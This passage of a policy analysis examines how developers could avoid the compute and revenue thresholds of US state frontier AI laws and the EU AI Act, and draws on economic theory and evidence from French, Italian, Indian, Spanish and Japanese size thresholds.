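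Suppose the small company stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and publishes the model. The retailer then trains it further with 2 × 10^25 operations of its own. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, which is above the threshold, but neither company has crossed the threshold on its own.

On a cumulative reading, the retailer must count the whole 1.1 × 10^26. The sentence includes "the original training run" without saying who carried it out, and the retailer is the developer that modified "a preceding foundation model". Morrison Foerster paraphrases the sentence roughly as the original run plus any later modifications. A commenter on Chilson's post asked why someone who fine-tunes a model would not have to include the original run. The reading also fits the acts' purpose, since a model's capabilities don't depend on how many companies trained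 it.

If each company counts only its own operations, neither is a frontier developer, because the small company has used 9 × 10^25 and the retailer 2 × 10^25. Nobody then owes even the basic transparency report for the model, although it took more than 10^26 operations to train. Chilson reads SB 53 this way because he takes the words "the person has used" to exclude computing power that someone else used.

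In California and New York, the separate reading is probably right about who is a frontier developer, even if the finished model is a frontier model. The retailer did not use the first 9 × 10^25 operations in any ordinary sense. The state could reply that the definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run, but this takes "used" far beyond its ordinary meaning. The question is more open in Illinois, where the definition requires only that a person train a frontier model "using computing power" of the required amount.

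Under the cumulative reading, if the published model already exceeds 10^26 operations, every company that fine-tunes it produces a model above the threshold, however little training it adds. A hospital group with $600 million in revenue that adapted such a model to its patient records could need an annual safety audit. The words "other material modifications" suggest that trivial changes don't count, but the acts set no minimum. New York's Department of Financial Services could set one by rule.

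The separate reading would also leave a gap inside corporate groups. The acts add together affiliates' revenue, but not their computing power. A parent could have one subsidiary train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second subsidiary continue with another 9 × 10^25. Neither subsidiary would be a frontier developer by itself, so the parent's $40 billion in revenue would not count. This crude manoeuvre would probably fail. By planning both stages, the parent would have initiated the training of the finished model, and in New York and Illinois the three companies look very much like a group acting in concert. California's state lawyers would have to show that the parent "used" both subsidiaries' computing power, which should not be hard if the parent directed and paid for everything.

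### European rules for modifiers and consortia

The EU's AI Act partly prevents companies from avoiding its duties by outsourcing training, because those duties fall on a model's "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider is the entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A retailer that commissions a model and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, no matter who trained it. If the laboratory sells the model under its own name, the laboratory is the provider, and the Act's safety duties for models with systemic risk apply to it regardless of its revenue. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

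The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be the provider. The American acts have no equivalent rule, so partners in a joint training run have to work out from the terms "initiated", "used" and "acting in concert" which of them owes the duties. Under the guidelines, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, always belongs to the same model, so a provider can't restart the compute count by paying a contractor to continue the training.

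An independent company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, such as the changes made and the new training data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the guidelines supply fallback figures because a modifier can't always find out the original's training compute. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 operations.

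The table shows how the rules treat the company that does the further training, assuming it places the resulting model on the EU market.

| Original model | Further training | Who does it | State acts, cumulative reading | State acts, separate reading | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Another company | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Not a provider (22% of the original) |
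| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | The same company | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Already the provider |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | Another company | Frontier developer if the change is material | Not a frontier developer | Not a provider (under 0.1%) |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Another company | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Provider, for the modification only (42%) |

A large company can stay outside the EU rule by keeping its own training to 30 per cent of the original model's. This gap does less damage than the same gap would in California, because the company that published the original model remains bound. Both original models in the table were trained with far more than 10^25 operations, so their publishers owe the full duties for systemic risk, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply at that level. The guidelines set out how the Commission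 will enforce the Act, but they are not binding law, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, included a rule for companies that modify existing models. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. The rule applied only if the original model was already above the threshold. It would have missed a retailer that added 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, and SB 53 contains no version of this rule.

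### More capability from less training

A company can also avoid the compute threshold by technical means, which makes it easier to divide the work between firms. Pistillo and Villalobos asked how a developer could build a more capable model without passing the compute thresholds in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 or the EU's AI Act. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the order has since been rescinded, but California adopted its figure of 10^26 operations.

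The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below it and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. The state acts close this gap for a single company by counting its later modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, which is still relevant when a different company does the further training.

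They derive the figure from a 2022 study of how language models improve with more training, known as the Chinchilla paper. A model's test loss measures how badly it predicts text. In that study it varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so an improvement of about 2 per cent is large enough to be real. Loss fell in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2 per cent improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute. That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up. Fine-tuning typically adds less than 1 per cent to the compute, so the rule would not affect most users of open models.

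The retailer's further training, at 22 per cent, is above this line but below the EU's one-third. The 15 per cent figure at least has a derivation, but it marks the smallest improvement a researcher could detect, not the point at which a model becomes more dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge exceptions, citing one method that greatly improves performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. No percentage rule of this kind would cover that method.

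Another technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the enlarged version. In published experiments, this took 20 to 76 per cent less computing power than training a model of the same size from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. A developer can also use more computing power each time the model answers a request. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more per answer can achieve the same performance with about 99 per cent less training compute. None of the three state acts counts computing power used to answer requests. However, this technique makes every answer more expensive, so it suits a company with a few valuable tasks better than one with millions of users.

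### Distillation

Distillation is the technique best suited to being split between companies. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student, for example on the teacher's answers. The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the computing power. A small laboratory could therefore train a teacher above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a large company could distil a student far below it and put that student on the market.

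New York's original act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if training the model it was distilled from had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, and if the distilled model's own training had cost more than $5 million in computing power at market prices. This applied even if the two models had different, unrelated developers.

The clause mainly affected companies that already trained frontier models, because it brought their smaller distilled models under the same duties. It drew criticism for burdening start-ups. Eden, in *New York's RAISE Act*, describes a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and must then prepare for disasters that kill a hundred people. Eden overlooks the original act's $100 million spending test, which would have exempted that company, as well as a retailer that spent $6 million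 distilling someone else's model and had trained no others.

The 2026 amendment removed the clause, so a distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations. The sentence on later modifications doesn't apply, because a student is a new model, not an altered version of its teacher. The compute the teacher uses to generate training examples probably doesn't count either, since the acts mention only training and modification. By contrast, a recital to the EU AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative compute.

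Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies for distillation and similar ways of reusing models, one of which is to divide the threshold by ten for reused models. That would make it 10^25 operations in the United States. The factor of ten is doubtful. Some of the results behind it compare the sizes of two models instead of the computing power used to train them, and in one experiment that did measure training compute, the best distilled models saved 60 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that most of these experiments were not designed to measure savings. They also argue that regulators could cope with the lower threshold because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. That argument is weaker now, since Crowell & Moring count a handful of models above 10^26.

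The other remedy is to cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, regardless of how much compute the student's own training used. This rule is much harder to evade through corporate structuring, because it applies no matter which company trained the teacher and which trained the student. But it would cover some very small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, which a team of six distilled from OpenAI's models. If a state combined the rule with the present revenue test, such a team would owe only the basic duties, while a retailer with $40 billion in sales would owe the full set. The state would still have to find out which models were distilled from which, and developers don't have to disclose that in the transparency report.

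## Economic theory: when avoiding a threshold pays

A company gains from staying out of the large category only if staying out costs it less than the duties would. It can stay out by selling less, or by dividing the business between companies whose revenue the acts don't add together. For a fast-growing AI laboratory, selling less is nearly always a bad idea. Dividing the business could make sense, but probably only if the law let an authority delay the release of a model.

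### Holding revenue down

Economists distinguish two kinds of threshold, as Kleven explains in *Bunching* (2016). A kink changes only the rate that applies above the threshold. If income tax rises from 20 to 30 per cent above some level of earnings, the first dollar above that level is taxed ten cents more than the last dollar below it. A notch makes the total bill jump at the threshold. The $500 million test creates a notch, because a company that crosses it by one dollar of sales takes on the full set of duties.

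Suppose the duties cost a company F a year regardless of its size, and it keeps a share m of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Its profit is mR\* at the threshold R\*, and mR − F at a higher revenue R. Crossing the threshold therefore pays only if m(R − R\*) is greater than F, so R must exceed R\* + F/m. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derive a similar range above an income tax threshold by dividing the jump in tax by the share of extra income that a taxpayer keeps. They call the range "strictly dominated" because anyone in it could work less, earn less before tax, and have more left after tax.

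If F is $20 million and m is 25 per cent, the range is $80 million wide. A company that expects to sell $560 million would make $15 million on the $60 million of sales above the threshold but pay $20 million in fixed costs, so it would do better to stop at $500 million. At $580 million, the extra profit would equal the fixed cost. These figures are illustrative, and nobody will know what the largest item costs until Illinois's first audits in 2028. Still, it is reasonable to treat the burden as a fixed sum. Suzuki and Asao attribute Japanese manufacturers' response to a sales-tax threshold mainly to compliance costs, not to the tax rate.

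Many AI companies lose money overall, but the margin m should reflect the value of one more sale, including the future business it brings. This value can be high even when research spending wipes out the company's profits. A higher m makes the range narrower, and at 50 per cent the range would be $40 million.

A laboratory whose revenue doubles every year goes from an annual rate of $500 million to $580 million in about two and a half months. Because the acts use revenue for whole calendar years, it may skip this range, earning $400 million one year and $800 million the next. Only about one in five such laboratories would have a calendar year with revenue in the range.

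Holding back is also more expensive for a growing company, because next year's sales usually build on this year's. A laboratory might be on course for annual sales of $580 million, then $1.16 billion, then $2.32 billion. If it stays at $500 million for all three years, it gives up $640 million in profit to save $60 million in compliance costs. If it holds back only in the first year and then doubles its sales annually as before, it loses $20 million in profit that year and $40 million the next, but saves only $20 million in compliance costs.

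Delaying sales until the next year costs a company much less than losing them. A laboratory heading for $510 million in annual sales could start a few large contracts in January instead of December and stay out of the large category for another year at almost no cost. This works only near the threshold, and a company that keeps growing would find it hard to repeat.

### Dividing the business

A company with billions in revenue can't shrink to $500 million, so to avoid the threshold it would have to separate its frontier developer from the rest of its business. Separation has a one-off cost S, for lawyers, tax on the transfer of assets and moving staff, and a yearly cost L. L arises because two companies need two finance departments, lenders may charge a small developer more than they charged its parent, and the former parent has to negotiate for things it could previously order the developer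 to do.

On the other side is the yearly saving A, made up of the compliance cost, the expected penalties and the expected loss from delayed releases. Future savings are worth less than present ones, so both yearly sums have to be discounted. Over five years at 10 per cent, a dollar a year is worth $3.79 today. Splitting pays if

3.79 × A > S + 3.79 × L.

If S is $50 million and L is $30 million, a real separation costs $164 million in today's money and is worthwhile only if the duties cost more than $43 million a year. The table compares three laws, using figures that are also invented. The first only requires large developers to do some cheap reporting. The second requires a framework and an annual audit, which together cost $20 million a year, and carries a one-in-three chance each year of a $3 million penalty. The third adds a power to block releases, and there is a one-in-four chance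 each year that the authority uses it. A block lasts four months and costs the developer $50 million a month in profit.

| Duties on large developers only | Yearly saving from splitting | Value over five years | Gain or loss after the cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | $1 million | $4 million | −$160 million |
| Framework and annual audit | $21 million | $80 million | −$84 million |
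| The same, with a power to block releases | $71 million | $269 million | +$105 million |

Avoiding the audit doesn't save enough to justify breaking up a business, and the penalty hardly changes that. Avoiding a power to block releases would justify it, because a delay costs more the more the model earns, while the price of an audit rises much less. None of the duties in the three state acts gives an authority this power. If a legislature added it and kept the revenue test, large developers would have a much stronger reason to divide. But they are also more expensive to divide, so the gain would not simply grow with the size of the company.

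These sums assume that the separation works. If a court finds that the parent still controls the developer, the company has paid for the split and owes the duties anyway. Under the third law in the table, the parent would need at least a 61 per cent chance of convincing a court that it lacks control for the split to be worthwhile. Many lawyers would hesitate to promise that, because the meaning of "control" in the acts is unclear. A parent could improve its chances by giving up more influence, but this raises L.

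Without the affiliate rule, a company could put its frontier work in a wholly owned subsidiary with sales below $500 million. If that cost $1 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, the total would be about $5 million in today's money, against the $80 million saved by avoiding the second law. Under the rule, the company must give up control to get the saving, and that is expensive. The rule does less to deter companies that were never combined. An investor choosing between 40 and 51 per cent of a new laboratory has no staff or assets to move, so S is close to zero and the duties need to cost only a little over $30 million a year for avoidance to pay.

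For ordinary small businesses, the costs of splitting can be low. *The “Small Business” Exemption Distortion*, a blog post from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, describes scrap dealers that neared a sales limit and reorganised as two firms, sometimes with a brother in charge of each. The costs it lists include duplicated jobs and separate marketing and production departments. Two scrapyards can operate separately without much loss, but a frontier training run needs one team and a very large amount of computing power in one place. An AI developer would find it easier to move sales into a separate company than to divide the training.

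### Estimating avoidance from firm sizes

If companies hold down their revenue to avoid a threshold, there should be more of them than expected just below it and fewer than expected just above it. Economists call the excess bunching. To measure it, they have to estimate how many companies would have been just below the threshold if it didn't exist.

In Kleven and Waseem's procedure, the researcher sorts taxpayers into narrow income bands and counts the taxpayers in each. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, and extends the curve across the gap. This curve is the counterfactual, and bunching is the observed count just below the threshold minus the count on the curve. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money launderers who keep transactions under the size that triggers a bank's alarm, sets out the method's two assumptions. The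 first is that people move in only one direction and over a limited distance. The second is that the true distribution is smooth across the threshold.

Suppose the curve predicts five firms for every $1 million of revenue around $500 million, and a researcher finds 30 more firms than expected just below the line. Dividing 30 by five gives an average reduction of $6 million, far less than the $80 million in the earlier example. The average is lower because most firms didn't respond. The curve predicts 400 firms between $500 million and $580 million, and 370 are still there, although all of them would be better off at $500 million. They may not know the rule, or may be unable to control their sales that closely.

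Because only 7.5 per cent of the firms responded, Kleven and Waseem's correction divides the 30 firms by 0.075. This gives 400 firms, or a reduction of $80 million, if every firm had responded. Such inertia is common. In their Pakistani tax records, about 90 per cent of wage earners in the dominated ranges stayed there. Bunching can therefore be small even when the incentive is strong, if people have yet to notice it.

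The method is poor at detecting splitting. A parent with $40 billion in sales and a separated developer with $50 million appear in the data as two companies, neither near the $500 million threshold. Sometimes the separated companies do fall just below a threshold, as in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009), which describes large Japanese firms that "masquerade" as several small ones. Researchers can then see a cluster below the threshold, but they need ownership records to tell a company that split from one that sold less.

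False reporting causes a similar problem, since the counts use the revenue that firms report. Kleven and Waseem partly got round this for wage earners by checking their returns against the income their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. A company can also lie about something other than its size. In the model in *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), firms bunch at the audit cutoff, but if the authority doesn't verify how they classify themselves, they can avoid the audit by misclassifying their data. A developer that understated its training compute would drop out of the frontier category without anything odd appearing in its revenue figures.

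A further difficulty is that researchers draw the curve using firms far from the threshold, and so must assume that the threshold hasn't affected them. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2024) shows how this assumption fails over several years. A firm that limits its sales one year to stay below the threshold starts the next year from a lower base, so its later sales are lower than they would otherwise have been, even when they are far from the threshold. Other firms stop filing and drop out of the data. Among American charities near a reporting threshold, Marx finds that this disappearance, probably through late filing or none at all, matters at least as much as bunching. His remedy is to follow the same organisations over time and compare the growth of those about to reach the threshold with the growth of those still far from it.

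These methods will not work on frontier developers for some time. Marx's charity data contain 264,770 observations, whereas only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold. If two laboratories reported $490 million next year, fitting a curve could not show whether this was avoidance or coincidence.

### Whether an exemption is worth its cost

A legislature might accept some avoidance if exempting small firms saves enough. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, show that lighter rules for small firms can make some people better off and nobody worse off, provided that compliance costs large firms proportionately less. The evidence for that condition is fairly good but not uniform. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* reports a study by Trebbi and Zhang in which the share of labour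 costs spent on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. Part of the rise may occur because firms lose exemptions as they grow.

*Does Size Matter* (Bradford 2004) gives the simplest formula for where to set the threshold. Compliance costs a firm a fixed sum FC plus α for each unit of its size, and the rule brings the public a benefit of β for each unit. The legislature should exempt a firm if the cost exceeds the benefit, which means any firm smaller than FC/(β − α). If compliance has a fixed cost of $20 million and no variable cost, and regulation prevents four cents of harm for every dollar of sales, the threshold should be $500 million in sales.

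Bradford's formula depends on the benefit of regulating a firm growing with the firm's size. That is true of most of his examples. A minimum wage helps more people at an employer with a thousand workers than at one with five, and a filter stops more smoke at a big factory than at a small one. Size matters much less to the benefit when the harm is catastrophic risk from AI. If the benefit is the same for every developer with a given model, whatever its sales, the formula no longer produces a minimum size. Even the smallest developer should then comply if the benefit exceeds the fixed cost, and if compliance costs rise with size, the smallest developer is the cheapest to regulate.

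A duty that costs $20 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 points. Neither calculation depends on the developer's revenue, so anyone who thinks such duties are worth imposing on a large developer needs a further reason to exempt a small one with an equally dangerous model. Nobody can measure reductions that small, so the calculations can't show that the duties are worth imposing in the first place.

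One possible reason is that sales partly indicate how much a model is used. A model with a hundred million users gives criminals more opportunities than one with a thousand, and Bradford accepts sales as a substitute for the real measure of harm if the two are strongly correlated. They may well be for misuse by paying customers. But thieves can steal the parameters of a model that has never been sold, a laboratory can lose control of one it uses only internally, and an open-weight release can reach millions of people without earning anything.

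Applying tax theory to safety obligations overstates the benefits of exemptions. *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) assumes that collecting tax from each firm costs the government a fixed amount. Exempting small firms saves this amount and loses little tax, because they would have paid little. Medium-sized firms cut their output to qualify, leaving a gap in the distribution of firm sizes called the missing middle. In the model, the government should raise the cutoff until the extra production costs from one more firm leaving the tax system equal the cost of collecting tax from it. A good policy can therefore cause considerable bunching below the cutoff, but only because the loss from each exempt firm is small. The model also doesn't allow firms to split.

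The model in Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) is closer to the AI case because its firms harm outsiders whether or not they are regulated, and regulation only reduces the harm from each unit they produce. The most efficient firms exceed the threshold and comply, a middle group shrinks to the threshold, and the rest are below it anyway. A firm that is only just willing to shrink gives up as much profit as it saves in compliance costs, so the net effect of its decision on society is the change in harm.

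Total harm can rise or fall when a firm shrinks to escape regulation. Suppose a regulated firm sells $600 million and causes one cent of harm per dollar of sales, for a total of $6 million. If it shrinks to $500 million to escape regulation and the harm rises to 1.1 cents per dollar, the total falls to $5.5 million and the public is better off. If the harm rises to two cents per dollar, the total rises to $10 million. Kaplow concludes that greater harm from unregulated firms favours a lower threshold, and that it may be best to have no exemption at all, however expensive compliance is.

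In Kaplow's model, avoidance can do some good because the firm produces less. But if the danger comes from what a model can do rather than how much of it a company sells, selling less doesn't reduce the danger. Splitting the company is worse, since the group need not even sell less. The public loses the protection, and the $164 million in the earlier example is spent on lawyers and duplicate departments. Bradford counts such spending, along with the cost of policing who qualifies, as a cost of the exemption, so the threshold should be lower than his simple formula suggests.

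Kaplow also points out that fines and lawsuits work badly against small firms, which may not have the money to pay. A developer with $50 million in sales could not compensate the victims of a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it would deter a company with $40 billion in sales. Economists usually give this as a reason to regulate in advance instead of relying on the courts, and it applies most strongly to the firms that size thresholds exempt.

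## Evidence from labour law and taxation

A company near a size threshold can keep its actual size down, underreport its size, or split into several legal entities. All three can produce the same cluster of companies just below the threshold, though only the first makes the company smaller. Labour and tax law offer good evidence for telling them apart, because many firms are near each threshold and researchers can sometimes check one official record against another.

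### France's peak at 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to organise elections for a works council, a body of staff representatives with its own budget and paid time. It also has to set up a profit-sharing scheme and, until recent reforms, had to set up a separate health and safety committee. In tax returns, the number of firms peaks sharply at 48 and 49 employees, drops at 50 and stays lower above that.

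*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used this shape to estimate what the rules cost. In its model, better managers run larger firms, and the rules work like a tax on labour that only firms above the threshold pay. Some managers who would otherwise employ a few more people stop at 49. More productive firms grow past the threshold but hire fewer people than they would without the tax. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, the paper found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. It estimated the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, which was €92 billion in 2019.

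*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) explains the same peak with a much smaller burden. In its model, a firm pays a one-off cost when it first reaches 50 employees, and then a payroll tax for as long as it stays above the threshold. The model best reproduced the drop at 50 with a one-off cost of about an average employee's yearly salary and a payroll tax of 0.04 per cent. Removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent if the number of firms stayed the same. If new firms could enter easily, the gain would be about a tenth of that.

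The peak shows that firms dislike crossing the threshold, but the peak alone can't show whether they are avoiding a one-time cost or a recurring one. The two models differ on this point, which is partly why their estimates are so far apart. The duties on large AI developers impose both kinds of cost, since writing a first safety framework is a one-time expense and developers must pay for an Illinois audit every year.

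Both studies also relied mainly on the headcount that employers reported on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked those figures against social security records, which list every declared private-sector job with its dates and hours. They recalculated each firm's size from these records using the tax form's definition, the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter. In the recalculated figures for 2006 and 2015, the number of firms falls smoothly through 50, without the peak at 49.

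Many employers misreport their number of employees even when nothing depends on it. Among firms with 30 to 70 employees, only 10 to 20 per cent report exactly the rebuilt figure. But the share reporting too few employees rises from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent as the rebuilt size approaches the threshold of 50. Understating by exactly one employee suddenly becomes more common at a rebuilt size of 50, by exactly two at 51, and so on, which gives a reported figure of 49 each time. Some firms more than 20 employees over the threshold still report 49. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, and nothing similar appears among firms that overstate their size.

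Employers risk almost nothing by reporting a false headcount, because the tax office generally doesn't use the number to calculate tax and so doesn't check it. In practice, reporting a lower headcount greatly helps employers avoid works council and profit-sharing duties, although these legally depend on a different measure, the full-time equivalent workforce. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 per cent where the reported headcount reaches 50, but not where the reconstructed full-time equivalent workforce does. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalent employees had not sent the state an election report. Profit-sharing payments follow the same pattern.

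Askenazy and colleagues attribute this to differences in who can see each number. The reported headcount is public, and unions and employees probably rely on it to learn whether they can demand a works council. Only an auditor appointed by the works council can see the full records needed for the legal count, so workers need a council before they can prove they are entitled to one. Labour inspectors can ask for the records, but thousands of pages of their reports contain no evidence that they check firm sizes. In one case, workers went to court in 2009 over profit-sharing for 2005. The two sides disagreed over whether the firm had employed 50.31 or 49.98 people in November 2004, and France's highest civil court accepted the workers' side's figures in 2017.

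These findings weaken the higher cost estimates. A firm that reports 49 employees but has 55 has given up no growth. Firms that report 49 go on to add as many employees as those that report just over 50. Firms on either side of the threshold also produce the same value per worker, whereas if the burden were heavy, only the more productive firms should cross. Firms that under-report had usually been growing faster and were more likely to be reaching 50 for the first time. This fits Gourio and Roys's view that crossing is expensive mainly the first time.

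Firms reporting 40 to 49 employees make about €6,400 a year in profit per employee, against €5,300 for firms above the threshold, a gap of €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this gap to works councils and profit-sharing, which looks too high because they value the council's budget, 0.2 per cent of payroll, at €29,000. That would require a payroll of €14.5 million for 50 people. At their own figure of €20 an hour, the payroll is about €1.6 million and the budget about €3,200. The two duties then explain roughly €30,000, a little over half of the gap. Higher social security contributions above the threshold may account for some of the rest.

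The threshold may still have a small effect on real size, because rebuilt headcounts vary slightly less from year to year just below it. The rules also impose some burden, or managers would not understate their headcounts. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that part of this burden is personal, since a manager who must deal with a works council gives up some authority. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a summary from IPP, the Paris research institute that published the work, calls for more direct compliance checks and for caution about estimates that assume firms obey the law.

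### The five-year rule

France relaxed its thresholds with the PACTE law of May 2019, whose supporters cited high estimates of the thresholds' cost, including the one by Garicano and colleagues. Since January 2020, many of the duties apply only after a company has been at or above a threshold for five consecutive calendar years, and a single year below it restarts the count. The duty to have a works council still applies after twelve consecutive months.

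For the duties it covers, the delay should give firms less reason to under-report their headcount when they first reach 50 employees. Firms that want to avoid a works council still have that reason, because the headcount test for a council covers only one year. The delay also gives firms a reason to drop to 49 employees, or report that they have, near the end of the five years, because one year at 49 postpones the delayed duties by at least five more. The under-reporting data end in 2015, so they can't show how firms have responded to the delay.

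A delay of this kind suits a firm that hovers around 50 employees but would be a poor choice for AI developers. A laboratory that first passed $500 million with sales of $600 million and doubled them every year would have sales of $9.6 billion in its fifth year above the threshold. Its duties would begin in the sixth year, when sales reached $19.2 billion.

### Enforcement in Italy, India and Spain

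Even a threshold that brings a serious duty can cause only small real reductions in firm size. Until reforms in the 2010s, an Italian firm with more than 15 employees could have to reinstate an unfairly dismissed worker, while a smaller firm could usually pay compensation instead. Fabiano Schivardi and Roberto Torrini, in *Identifying the Effects of Firing Restrictions through Size-Contingent Differences in Regulation* (2008), tracked firms from year to year and found that those just below the threshold were about two percentage points less likely to grow than expected. When they projected these yearly changes forward, they found only a modest long-run effect on the distribution of firm sizes, because firms that stay at 15 employees for a year often grow past it later.

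Several Indian labour regulations apply only to firms with ten or more workers. In *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (2020), Amrit Amirapu and Michael Gechter used the distribution of firm sizes to estimate that these regulations raise the cost of labour by 35 per cent. The result held when they allowed for misreporting. The cost was higher where firms were more exposed to corruption, which suggests that firms were avoiding both the duties and inspectors who might demand bribes. The same rule can therefore lead to different amounts of avoidance, depending on who enforces it.

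Spain's large-taxpayer unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue, but passing that threshold doesn't change the taxes they owe, so the effect of enforcement can be separated more clearly from the effect of the tax itself. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms bunch below €6 million to avoid the closer monitoring. The bunching was stronger in sectors where sales leave more of a paper trail, presumably because monitoring is a greater threat when inspectors have good records to examine.

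The Spanish result is the closest of the three to the Illinois audit, because an audit also exposes a company to closer scrutiny of whether it meets its existing obligations. The result suggests that some companies would try to avoid an audit even if it were free.

### Splitting to save tax in Japan

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3 per cent in April 1989. A business normally pays the government the tax it collects from customers minus the tax it pays to suppliers. To spare small businesses the bookkeeping, Japan let any business with sales of up to 500 million yen ($3.3 million) assume that its taxed purchases were 80 per cent of its sales. The business then paid 3 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, or 0.6 per cent of sales.

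This gave a hidden subsidy to businesses that bought less than the rule assumed. A company whose purchases were 65 per cent of sales should have paid 3 per cent of the other 35 per cent. Under the simplified scheme, it kept the tax on the 15 percentage points between its assumed and actual purchases. On sales of 500 million yen, that came to 0.03 × 0.15 × 500 million = 2.25 million yen, or about $15,000 a year. The subsidy ended once sales exceeded the threshold, but a group could still get it by splitting a company with sales of a billion yen into two equal companies, without losing customers or control.

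The law tried to prevent this, but its rule was easy to avoid. It counted a new company together with its parent only if the parent had founded it with non-cash assets and related parties closely held its shares. Even then, the tax office treated the two separately in later years if they belonged to different industries. Few Japanese companies founded subsidiaries this way, because an outsider had to value the assets.

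In a 2006 draft of the study, Onji compared the sales of about 14,800 companies belonging to corporate groups in 1988 and 1990. The density of companies rose by 12.4 per cent at the threshold of 500 million yen and fell between roughly 570 million and 990 million yen. A company in that range can split into two companies that are both below the threshold. Changes in the companies' industries, ages and other characteristics explained only about 5 per cent of the increase at the threshold. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when Japan no longer had a threshold at that level, found no significant shift.

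To distinguish splitting from lower sales, Onji also examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. If groups were splitting, more of their new companies should have been small while the tax advantage was largest. After the tax began, a new subsidiary was 7.3 percentage points more likely to have sales below 500 million yen, after controlling for its industry, age and business conditions. Onji concludes that tax was the reason for 10.7 to 12.7 per cent of the new companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991.

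The S-Line trucking group, whose 41 subsidiaries all had the same legal representative, had to change little to gain the tax advantage. In November 1988, as the tax bill went through parliament, the group founded a new company that shared a representative, address and telephone number with an existing subsidiary. The two companies had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. The group founded another company in 1990 and merged it back into the existing subsidiary in 1994, after Japan had reduced the tax advantage. Onji estimates that the three companies saved 14 million yen, or $93,000, between 1989 and 1991.

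Groups reorganised to save only $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company, and most did so within 18 months. They were mainly smaller groups, since such sums matter little to large ones. They often separated their transport divisions, which already ran fairly independently. The number of companies founded for tax reasons began to fall in late 1990, before the government confirmed that it would cut the tax advantage. Onji attributes the fall to groups having already separated the divisions that were cheapest to separate.

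This avoidance cost the government about 22 billion yen ($152 million) in 1990. That was only 3.4 per cent of the revenue it lost through its favourable treatment of small businesses, because most of the money went to businesses that really were small. The economic waste was also at most 22 billion yen, since a sensible company would not spend more on splitting than it saved in tax. Regulators can't treat avoidance of a safety rule so lightly, because a single developer that escapes the rule may have one of the most dangerous models.

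### Keeping workers off German boards

German companies have found ways around laws that require them to give employees seats on the supervisory board, which oversees a company's managers. This duty affects control of the company more than its costs. A 1976 law lets employees elect half the board in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, and another law gives them a third of the seats in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees.

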